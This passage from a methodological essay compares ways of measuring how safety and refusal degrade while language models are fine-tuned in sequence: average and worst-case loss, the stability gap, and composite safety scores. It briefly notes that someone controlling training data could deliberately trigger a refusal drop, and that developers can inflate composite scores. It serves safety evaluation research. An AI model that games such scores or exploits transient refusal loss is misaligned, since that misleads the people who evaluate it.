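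The original formula still suits behaviour that the model has to learn during the stage, such as following a revised policy. Suppose that at the start, 10% of a model's answers to the revised prompts follow the new policy. One training method raises this share to 50% after 20 updates and 80% after 40, and another raises it to 20% and 80% at the same points. The areas are 47% and 37%, so the formula correctly scores the faster method higher. Prompts whose right answer has not changed need a different measure.

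### The area between the reference and the curve

For those prompts, the useful quantity is the area between the reference level and the score curve. Let d(k) be the loss at Mk, which is the reference checkpoint's score minus Mk's score. For an attack success rate, where higher is worse, the subtraction runs the other way. Joining the losses with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the number of stages gives

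Average loss = 1/T × Σ ½ × [d(k−1) + d(k)], for k = 1 to T

This is the trapezoid rule. Two of the sequences in which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave Mistral-7B plain fine-tuning show what it adds. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent:

| Sequence | Order of tasks | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code, summaries, science | 52.1 | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| B | Science, summaries, code | 52.1 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 |

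In sequence A the losses are 0, 7.1, 20.4 and 24.1 points. Averaging the losses at the start and end of each stage gives 3.55, 13.75 and 22.25, with a mean of 13.2. In sequence B the losses are 0, 13.3, 20.8 and 5.8 points, and the same calculation gives a mean of 12.3. The final loss is about four times as large in A as in B, but the mean losses are nearly the same. The 0.9-point difference between them could easily be noise, since its standard error is about 2 points if we treat the rates as independent. The 15-point improvement at the end of B is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real.

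The choice between final and average loss can change which order of tasks looks best. Of the six orders tested on Mistral, order B had the smallest final loss. Training on science, then code, then summaries had the smallest average loss, 9.6 points, and ended 10.4 points above M0. On Llama-3-8B, that same order ended 22.1 points above M0, with an average loss of 10.7 points. Training on summaries, then science, then code ended only 18.8 points above M0, but its average loss was 21.8 points because training on summaries first did much of the damage immediately.

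The trapezoid rule assumes that the score changes steadily between checkpoints, which suits a model that keeps training while people use it. Many developers instead release a checkpoint and keep it in use until the next one is ready. If M1, M2 and M3 are each in use for the same length of time, the average loss is the plain mean of their losses, 17.2 points for A and 13.3 for B. Over the training period, when users had M0, M1 and M2 in turn, the averages are 9.2 and 11.4, which makes B the worse sequence.

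The average loss can also depend on whether the horizontal axis counts stages or updates. The formula gives every stage the same width, which makes no difference in these experiments because every stage had 936 updates. If the third stage had been eight times as long as each of the others, weighting each stage's average by its number of updates would give an average loss of 19.5 points for A and 13.0 for B.

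A token axis gives more weight to stages with long documents. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) uses one to report medical test scores after every 5 billion tokens of further pre-training. For a model in use, the number of requests answered is often the most informative axis, because the average loss then measures how many more harmful answers users received. A report should name the axis it uses.

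Gains and losses can also cancel in the average. A model that spends half the sequence 10 points below M0 and the other half 10 points above it has an average loss of zero. If the average left out the gains, noise alone could look like a loss, as it can in *PATH-Bench*, so it is safer to keep the gains in the average and report the score of each checkpoint.

### Worst checkpoint, largest fall and time beyond a limit

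An average loss of 2 points can mean a loss of 2 points throughout, or a loss of 20 points for a tenth of the time and none otherwise. Three other measures help tell these cases apart. The loss at the worst checkpoint is the largest d(k). The largest single-stage fall is the biggest drop in safety between neighbouring checkpoints. Time beyond a limit is the share of the sequence in which the loss exceeds a fixed amount, here 10 points.

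| Measure | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 24.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Average loss | 13.2 points | 12.3 points |
| Loss at the worst checkpoint | 24.1 points (M3) | 20.8 points (M2) |
| Largest single-stage fall | 13.3 points (stage 2) | 13.3 points (stage 1) |
| Time more than 10 points worse than M0 | 59% | 66% |

The last row again uses straight lines between checkpoints. Sequence B rises above the limit of 62.1% about three quarters of the way through stage 1 and drops below it about 72% of the way through stage 3. The result depends heavily on the limit. If the limit is an attack success rate of 70%, A is above it for 40% of the sequence and B for only 19%. The developer should therefore fix the limit before seeing the scores.

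The final loss matters most when the developer releases only the last checkpoint, because users never encounter the earlier ones. Sequence B is clearly better by this measure. The average loss estimates the total harm when the model is in use throughout the sequence. If harmful requests arrive at a steady rate, A gives about 132 more harmful answers per thousand such requests than M0 would, and B about 123 more. Time beyond a limit suits a developer who has promised to keep the rate of harmful answers below a fixed level. The worst checkpoint matters when a single harmful answer could be very serious, or when attackers can keep trying until the model is at its weakest.

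The largest single-stage fall is mainly useful for finding the cause of a loss. It points to the German summaries in A and the science questions in B. A developer can also use it as a trigger for stopping training. On its own it misses gradual loss, for the same reason that a limit against the previous checkpoint does.

Noise exaggerates the loss at the worst checkpoint, just as it inflates the best score so far (by 0.85 standard deviations on average for three equally safe checkpoints). A developer should therefore retest the worst checkpoint on fresh prompts.

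### The stability gap

Testing only at the end of each stage can miss a drop during the stage. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every update. Accuracy on the old tasks fell sharply just after a new task began and then partly recovered. They called this temporary drop the stability gap. It occurred even with experience replay.

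Their main measure takes the lowest accuracy on each old task at any test since the classifier learned it, and averages these minimums over the tasks. The result depends on how often they tested:

| Updates between tests | Handwritten digits, two classes at a time | Photographs, five classes at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 3.1% |

With digits, testing every 100 updates missed most of the drop in accuracy. With photographs, the classifier's final average accuracy was 32.9%, although its accuracy on a typical old task had been close to zero at some point.

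The gap was deeper when the new task was less like the old ones. When De Lange and colleagues rotated digits by 80 degrees instead of 10 from one task to the next, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They explain the gap by how training balances learning the new task against retaining the old ones. When a new task begins, the model already fits the stored examples, so replaying them has almost no effect on the weights. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new task, and replay starts to restore performance on the stored examples only after those updates have damaged it. EWC and Learning without Forgetting have the same weakness, because their penalties are zero until the model has moved away from its earlier state. Distillation from M0 also has it in the first stage of fine-tuning, because that stage starts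 from M0. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured attack success only at the ends of stages, so their results can't rule out a brief loss of refusal in between.

Plain fine-tuning has no mechanism for restoring the model's earlier performance. On the digits, it also caused most of its damage within 10 updates, but the damage lasted. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on old tasks had fallen by an average of 99.7 points.

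Language models show similar drops. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) lists further pre-training among the settings where the stability gap appears. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks from *TRACE*, accuracy on some tasks fell to zero and later rebounded. New training methods still target this problem. *STABLE* (2026) pulls the weights back more strongly when they drift beyond a set distance from their values before the new task. It was tested on image models and models that combine images with text.

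The evidence on refusal is mixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models after each of five passes over the training data. The harm rate generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. Both of their 8-billion-parameter models finished close to where they started, so a single test at the end would have found almost no change. Fraser and colleagues found no recovery over five passes with Llama-3.2-1B or Mistral-7B, whose compliance rates either kept rising or stayed high. Llama-3.2-1B, the only model in both studies, ended less safe than it began in each. The results for the other models may differ partly because the first study counted harmful answers and the second counted compliance.

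Neither study could have detected a drop as brief as those in the image classifiers. One pass in Fraser and colleagues' experiments took about 230 updates, whereas the fall in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with fictional people took 150.

Such an early fall also makes the trapezoid rule inaccurate. In that experiment, accuracy slowly recovered to about 20% over the rest of a very long stage. Applied to only the first and last checkpoints, the rule would give an average loss of 40 points, but the model was 80 to 90 points below its starting level for almost the whole stage.

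Testing after every update is rarely practical for a language model. Testing 240 prompts after each of 936 updates would require 224,640 answers per stage. Since the sharpest changes tend to come early, a more practical plan is to test after 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 936 updates, which requires 1,680 answers. The average loss must then weight each interval by its length. If nobody uses the model in the middle of a stage, the tests within the stage help only to explain a loss. They matter much more for a model that learns while in use, and De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls such a model's training data could deliberately cause a drop.

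More frequent testing also changes the largest fall between neighbouring tests, because a 20-point drop spread evenly over ten tests appears as ten drops of 2 points. De Lange and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest fall between any two tests within a window, such as 100 consecutive tests. Their measure is more sensitive to noise, however. On the digits, it was 21.2 points with 1,000 test images per task and 27.8 with 100.

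### Task forgetting as a sign of lost alignment

Tests of new skills are often easier to run than tests of refusal, so a developer might hope that a model which keeps its skills has also kept its alignment. Bach and colleagues measured both as they fine-tuned three aligned models on general instructions (Dolly), arithmetic (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2), in that order. They trained each model for one pass over each dataset and repeated every run with three random seeds.

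The attack success rates below are averages over the checkpoints after each stage, on 520 harmful requests labelled by Llama Guard 3. Backward transfer and the largest drop measure accuracy on the new tasks. The third method trains the model only on examples with mid-sized gradients.

| Model | Method | Backward transfer on tasks | Largest single-stage drop on a task | Average attack success rate (± standard deviation) |
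|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | −1.7 | 11.8 | 36.7% ± 13.6 |
| | O-LoRA | −8.8 | 21.4 | 16.5% ± 19.7 |
| | Mid-sized gradients | −1.8 | 2.7 | 10.2% ± 7.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | +0.2 | 8.4 | 44.2% ± 22.5 |
| | O-LoRA | +6.4 | not given | 23.3% ± 28.0 |
| | Mid-sized gradients | −1.7 | 5.4 | 18.3% ± 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | −18.5 | 32.5 | 16.6% ± 7.7 |
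| | O-LoRA | −12.4 | 15.3 | 6.8% ± 6.5 |
| | Mid-sized gradients | −4.3 | 5.6 | 6.0% ± 5.4 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1 forgot essentially none of its new skills, yet it complied with 44.2% of harmful requests on average. Qwen3 forgot far more and complied with 16.6%. A developer who used task forgetting to judge which model's refusal had weakened more would have chosen the wrong one. Different starting points can't explain this, because LLaMA-3.1's M0 complied with 3.2% of the requests, so its compliance rose by 41.0 points on average, while Qwen3's could not have risen by more than 16.6 points even if its M0 had refused everything.

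Comparing methods on the same model shows no consistent relationship between task forgetting and attack success rate either. Bach and colleagues argue that examples with large gradients cause models to lose both task skills and refusal. The Qwen3 results fit that explanation, since the method with the least task forgetting also had the lowest attack success rate. But on Qwen2.5, O-LoRA forgot about five times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, while its attack success rate was less than half as high. On LLaMA-3.1, training on examples with mid-sized gradients gave slightly worse backward transfer than ordinary fine-tuning but a much lower attack success rate. Refusal therefore needs separate tests, even when a model keeps its skills.

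The +0.2 for LLaMA-3.1 also hides a temporary loss. Its arithmetic accuracy was 23.4% after the arithmetic stage, 15.0% after the medical stage and 24.6% at the end. Average forgetting doesn't show this dip either, but the largest drop from one checkpoint to the next, 8.4 points, does. Bach and colleagues don't report the corresponding figure for attack success, the largest rise.

The standard deviations suggest that some of those rises were large. Bach and colleagues label the standard deviations as variation over three seeds, but attribute the large ones to differences between the four stages. For O-LoRA on LLaMA-3.1, the mean is 23.3% and the standard deviation is 28.0. Because a rate can't be negative, a standard deviation that large means the rate at some checkpoint was close to 50% or higher.

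The mean and standard deviation don't show when that happened. For example, rates of 65.3%, 9.3%, 9.3% and 9.3% have this mean and standard deviation in any order. If the high rate came first, the model recovered and finished 6 points above M0, but if it came last, the model finished 62 points above M0 and would be unfit for release. Printing all four rates would take hardly any more space and would let readers calculate the final, average and worst losses.

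## Combining several properties in one number

A composite score is one number computed from the scores of several properties, usually by averaging them. A developer who compares eight training methods on refusal, honesty and over-refusal will rarely find one that is best on all three, but can still rank the methods by a composite. The developer can also set a limit on the composite to decide when to make a repair during training or whether to release a model, since both decisions need a yes-or-no rule.

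### The composite in SafeAnchor

Guo and colleagues use a composite to rank methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning. Their safety score is

Safety score = 1/3 × [refusal rate + truthfulness + (100 − bias)]

The refusal rate comes from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, truthfulness from TruthfulQA, and bias from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. All three are percentages. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 91.4 before fine-tuning. The table shows the score after three and five stages of fine-tuning, with the retention ratio in brackets.

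| Method | After three stages | After five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 (47.7%) | 24.9 (27.2%) |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 (70.9%) | 50.9 (55.7%) |
| SafeGrad, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety | 67.4 (73.7%) | 54.3 (59.4%) |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 (93.2%) | 81.6 (89.3%) |

A large enough fall in a composite shows that more than one component fell. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the composite by 47.8 points over three stages, or 143.4 points summed over its three components. If each component lies between 0 and 100, none can lose more than 100 points, so at least two must have fallen.

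SafeAnchor's own fall is harder to interpret. It lost 6.2 points, or 18.6 in total, and many different changes add up to that. The component scores below are invented, because the paper gives only the composite:

| | Refusal | Truthfulness | 100 − bias | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Equal losses | 91.8 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Loss of refusal alone | 79.4 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 85.2 |
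| Larger loss of refusal, gain in truthfulness | 69.4 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 85.2 |

All three outcomes have a retention ratio of 93.2%. In the third row, though, the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse has risen from 2% to 20.6%.

SafeAnchor checks refusal on held-out prompts after each stage, and any necessary repair brought the rate back above 86.8%. Refusal on those prompts therefore can't have fallen by more than 13.2 points, even if it started at 100%. If the main refusal test gave similar rates, at least 5.4 of the 18.6 points came from truthfulness or bias.

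The repair limit seems to mix two quantities. The method's description defines it as 95% of M0's refusal rate, but the appendix calculates it as 95% of 91.4, which is M0's composite score. The two limits are equal only if M0 also refused 91.4% of the prompts. If M0 refused 98%, a limit of 86.8% would allow a fall of 11.2 points instead of the intended 4.9.

Evidence from outside the composite also supports SafeAnchor's lead over the other methods. When Guo and colleagues added adversarial text designed to break refusal, SafeAnchor's model still refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad's. The composite therefore ranks the methods reasonably well, but it gives a poor picture of what SafeAnchor lost.

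### Checking the starting score

A composite of 91.4 means M0's three components add up to 274.2. If none of them can exceed 100, each must be at least 74.2. Published truthfulness scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat are well below that. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that 60.6% of the model's answers to TruthfulQA were truthful and 57.0% were both truthful and informative. *TruthFlow* (2025), which used GPT-4 as the judge on half of the questions, reports that 49.4% were truthful. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, a truthfulness score of 60.6 would give a composite of only 86.9.

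A different prompt or judge could account for the gap, and without the component scores nobody can tell. Another possible explanation lies in the bias component. For questions whose text contains the answer, *BBQ* (2021) defines the bias score as

Bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the bias score is multiplied by the share of wrong answers. A model that favours answers against the stereotype gets a negative score, which would make 100 − bias greater than 100, so the formula would count this fault as extra safety. With 60.6% truthfulness and perfect refusal, a bias score of −13.6% would produce the composite of 91.4.

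The same formula gives full marks for guessing. As *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) explains, the bias score measures whether answers lean towards the stereotype, so random answers give a bias of about zero. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, replies "I have no comment" to every TruthfulQA question and answers BBQ at random. Its composite score would be about 100 if the truthfulness score doesn't also require answers to be informative.

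### Five Mistral models with nearly the same average

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado published separate scores for Mistral-7B, so we can calculate a composite from them. The table subtracts their attack success and over-refusal rates (the latter on OR-Bench-Hard) from 100 to get the model's success rates. It then averages the two, first with equal weights and then with the score on harmful requests counting double.

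| Condition | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused | Equal weights | Harm counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 47.9 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.4 | 96.1 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| Supervised replay | 99.0 | 33.6 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 53.3 | 81.9 | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| Combined condition | 92.9 | 39.5 | 66.2 | 75.1 |

With equal weights, all five results are within 4.4 points of one another. Supervised replay and distillation differ by only 1.3 points, although the model trained with supervised replay complied with 1% of harmful requests and the one trained with distillation complied with almost half. When harm counts double, supervised replay moves from third place to first, 14.4 points ahead of distillation.

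The ranking changes well before the weight on harm doubles. Solving for the weights at which two conditions tie shows which one comes first:

| Weight on harmful requests | First place |
|---|---|
| Below 34.2% | Plain fine-tuning |
| 34.2% to 48.6% | M0 |
| 48.6% to 51.4% | Distillation |
| Above 51.4% | Supervised replay |

Distillation scores highest only within a range of weights less than three percentage points wide, which includes equal weights. At every weight, either distillation or supervised replay scores higher than the combined condition.

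Changing the over-refusal test has an even larger effect. Replacing OR-Bench-Hard with XSTest moves the combined condition into first place, which no choice of weights could do before. The equally weighted averages are then 71.6 for M0, 63.8 for plain fine-tuning, 85.5 for supervised replay, 72.7 for distillation and 87.8 for the combined condition.

On Llama-3-8B, the composite would have failed to trigger a repair after plain fine-tuning, even though harmful answers increased. The drop in over-refusal outweighed that increase, so the equally weighted average rose from 60.9 to 75.3, the best score of the five conditions.

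### Weights hidden in the tests

An average that gives every test the same weight still gives some properties more influence than others, for at least three reasons.

The simplest source of unintended weighting is the number of tests per property. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used four sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones. An average of all six would give the harmful requests two thirds of the weight. Averaging within each property first prevents this. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) similarly averages within each benchmark first when a benchmark reports several metrics.

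The spread of the scores matters too, because a test on which all models score alike can't affect their ranking. Across the five Mistral conditions, the rate of safe answers to harmful requests varies by 68.6 points. The rate of help with harmless requests varies by 62.5 points on OR-Bench-Hard but by only 25.2 on XSTest. When the average uses XSTest, the safe-answer rate therefore has most of the influence on the ranking, which explains why the two methods with the lowest attack success rates moved to the top.

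Rescaling every test to the same spread removes this effect but makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. If the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, adding a very poor model changes the scores of the rest. *Seclens* (2026), a comparison of models that look for security flaws, avoids this by scaling against fixed limits. For retention, the limits could be the scores of M0 and the pretrained model, provided the two differ clearly.

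Correlated tests are the third source of hidden weight. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on a public leaderboard that averages six ability tests. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the average counted roughly the same ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth place. When Sha and Zhao drew weights at random, the leader changed in 38% of trials. The choice of tests affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did, as in the Mistral example. The leaderboard's tests measure capability, but averaging several sets of similar harmful requests would similarly count refusal more than once.

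When two properties trade off against each other, the average can lose nearly all information about both. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on this. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores after rescaling them to the same spread. For any positive weights, the composite's correlation with at least one of the two can't exceed

√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

The rank correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro gives a limit of 0.99, so their average represents both well. Across the five Mistral conditions, the correlation between the two success rates is −0.99, which gives a limit of about 0.06.

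Five results are too few for a general claim, but the trade-off also appears elsewhere. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that training configurations with higher helpfulness tended to have lower safety, following a single line with an R² of 0.77. That corresponds to a correlation of −0.88 and a limit of 0.25.

A developer can also raise a composite score easily without improving the model much. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a model first. If the score is the average of ten tests, a model 2 points behind the leader needs 20 more points in total to catch up, and it can get them all from one test. A developer who selects training methods by their composite score may unintentionally do the same by favouring whichever property is easiest to improve.

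### Separate scores and separate limits

The simplest alternative is a profile, which lists the change in each property since M0. For Mistral after supervised replay, the profile would be "attack success −51.1, over-refusal +53.4", which is clearly different from distillation's −5.4 and +5.1. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) recommends that audits of AI agents report the full list of scores first and include any single number only as an addition.

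A profile, which reports each property separately, can show failures that an average hides. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the six best models all averaged above 83% over ten areas of safety, yet none of them gave safe answers to most of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. But profiles grow quickly. Measuring ten properties at ten checkpoints produces 100 numbers, and a developer still has to decide how to act on them.

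Evaluators can turn the profile into a pass-or-fail decision by setting a limit for each property. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average with positive weights, a system that is worse on a critical property can still score higher overall. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 0 average 66.7, while scores of 60, 60 and 60 average 60. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have passed every limit, but shouldn't be used to decide which ones pass.

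*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) labels an answer critical if any one of seven harm scores reaches 0.4, and uses a weighted average only as a summary.

Separate limits also have drawbacks. A model with an attack success rate of 9.9% passes a 10% limit and one with 10.1% fails, although no realistic test could distinguish them. False alarms also become more likely as limits are added. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of failing a model that should pass, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A developer can reduce this chance by retesting any failed property on fresh prompts, but this also misses some real failures.

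### The worst property and other means

Some composites give more weight to weak scores. The strictest is the minimum, which uses only the lowest score. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, falls between the minimum and the ordinary average. The table applies all three to the Mistral results, along with the limits used earlier (an attack success rate of at most 10% and over-refusal of at most 20%).

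| Condition | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Worst property | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 47.9 | Attack success |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.3 | 54.1 | 30.4 | Attack success |
| Supervised replay | 66.3 | 57.7 | 33.6 | Over-refusal |
| Distillation | 67.6 | 66.1 | 53.3 | Attack success |
| Combined condition | 66.2 | 60.6 | 39.5 | Over-refusal |

The stricter scores separate the models more clearly, but distillation ranks first on all three, and none of them shows that every model exceeds a limit.

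The worst-property score prevents a gain elsewhere from hiding a severe loss. But it ignores every improvement outside the worst property, as *VAHBench* (2026) points out. If a repair cut distillation's attack success rate from 46.7% to 10%, the score would rise from 53.3 to only 81.9, because over-refusal would then be the worst property. Further cuts in attack success wouldn't raise the score. The score also requires all properties to share a scale.

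Noise makes the worst-property score too low on average, just as it makes the best score to date too high. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) reports that the usual formula for the worst-property score's uncertainty fails when two properties are nearly tied for the lowest score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places these scores in one family, the power means:

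Power mean = [1/n × Σ s(i)^p]^(1/p)

Here s(i) is the score on property i, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p becomes very negative. Choosing p is therefore another way of weighting the properties. At p = −1, a small gain on a property that scores 30 raises the result nine times as much as the same gain on one that scores 90.

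When p is 0 or less, a single zero makes the whole score zero. The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a tiny number, but then the result depends on that number. Fourati applied the family to GPT-5's scores in ten areas of ability, one of which was zero. The ordinary average was 58%, while the geometric mean was 16% with one millionth in place of the zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) replaces zeros with one billionth, which would halve GPT-5's geometric mean to 8%. Alignment scores can also reach zero, for instance when a model never admits ignorance.

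Different types of mean rank models similarly when models that do well on one property also do well on the others, but the choice matters more when there are trade-offs. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how 26 models handle long documents, found that arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means gave nearly identical rankings, with no model moving more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which compares 42 small models that process images and text, some models moved by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic means. For Mistral, the combined condition comes first with 69.9 if harm counts double in the geometric mean, ahead of supervised replay with 69.1, although no weighted arithmetic mean of the same two scores puts it first.

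### Comparison without weights

Some comparisons need no weights. If one model is at least as good as another on every property and better on at least one, it Pareto-dominates the other, and no choice of positive weights can reverse their order.

None of the five Mistral conditions dominates another, because ranking them by attack success rate gives the reverse of ranking them by over-refusal. On Llama, the combined condition does better than distillation on both attack success (1.4% against 4.9%) and OR-Bench-Hard (72.3% against 74.9%), so it dominates on those two tests. But distillation refuses fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest (4.5% against 10.5%), so neither dominates once XSTest is included. The more properties a comparison covers, the less often one model dominates another. Small differences should count as ties, since noise alone can create or destroy dominance.

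Ranking model A above model B if it is better on more properties avoids having to choose weights for the scores, but it does not always produce a complete ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a benchmark covering 57 subjects, using measures of accuracy and efficiency. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. No model comes first because each loses to another. The paper found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

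Averaging each model's rank across the measures avoids circular rankings. However, in 44 subjects Gordienko and colleagues could reverse the order of two models by adding a third to the comparison. A developer who used average ranks could therefore see one training method overtake another only because someone added a third method to the table.

Voting does work when the models can be ordered so that each measure has one best point and gets steadily worse on either side of it. Ordering the models from permissive to cautious might satisfy this for refusal and over-refusal, but honesty may not fit the same order. Voting also ignores the size of each difference and weights every property equally.

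### Choosing the weights openly

Defenders of composite scores can reply that every decision weighs the properties anyway. A developer who releases the distilled Mistral model instead of the one trained with supervised replay has accepted more harmful answers in exchange for fewer needless refusals. A formula at least makes the trade-off explicit, while a developer reading a profile of separate scores can weigh the properties differently from one decision to the next.

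The reply is correct, but it supports weights that come from the decision at hand, which a plain average of test scores rarely has. For Mistral, choosing supervised replay over distillation prevents 45.7 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and causes 48.3 extra refusals per 100 harmless requests that look dangerous. Suppose users send 20 such harmless requests for every harmful one. Supervised replay then causes about 21 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevents (20 × 48.3 / 45.7), so it is the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than 21 times as bad as a needless refusal. Almost everyone would say that instructions for making a nerve agent are that bad, but most people would not say the same of a rude joke. Separate rates for each kind of harm are therefore more useful than one overall attack success rate. Real users' requests will also be easier to classify than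 those in OR-Bench-Hard, so the developer should estimate both rates from real use where possible.

Different users of the same results will need different weights. *Seclens* publishes a separate set of weights for each type of decision-maker, and *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets readers choose how to weight a model's safety against its capability. Both approaches require the component scores.

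A study that reports a composite should therefore print every component at M0 and at each later checkpoint, with the formula and the direction of each score. It should apply limits on single properties first, then use the composite to rank only the models that pass them all. It should also state how much the composite's weights can change before a different model ranks first, and repeat the ranking with another test for each property. For Mistral, this would mean reporting that distillation ranks first only when harm has between 48.6% and 51.4% of the weight, and that it falls to third when XSTest replaces OR-Bench-Hard.
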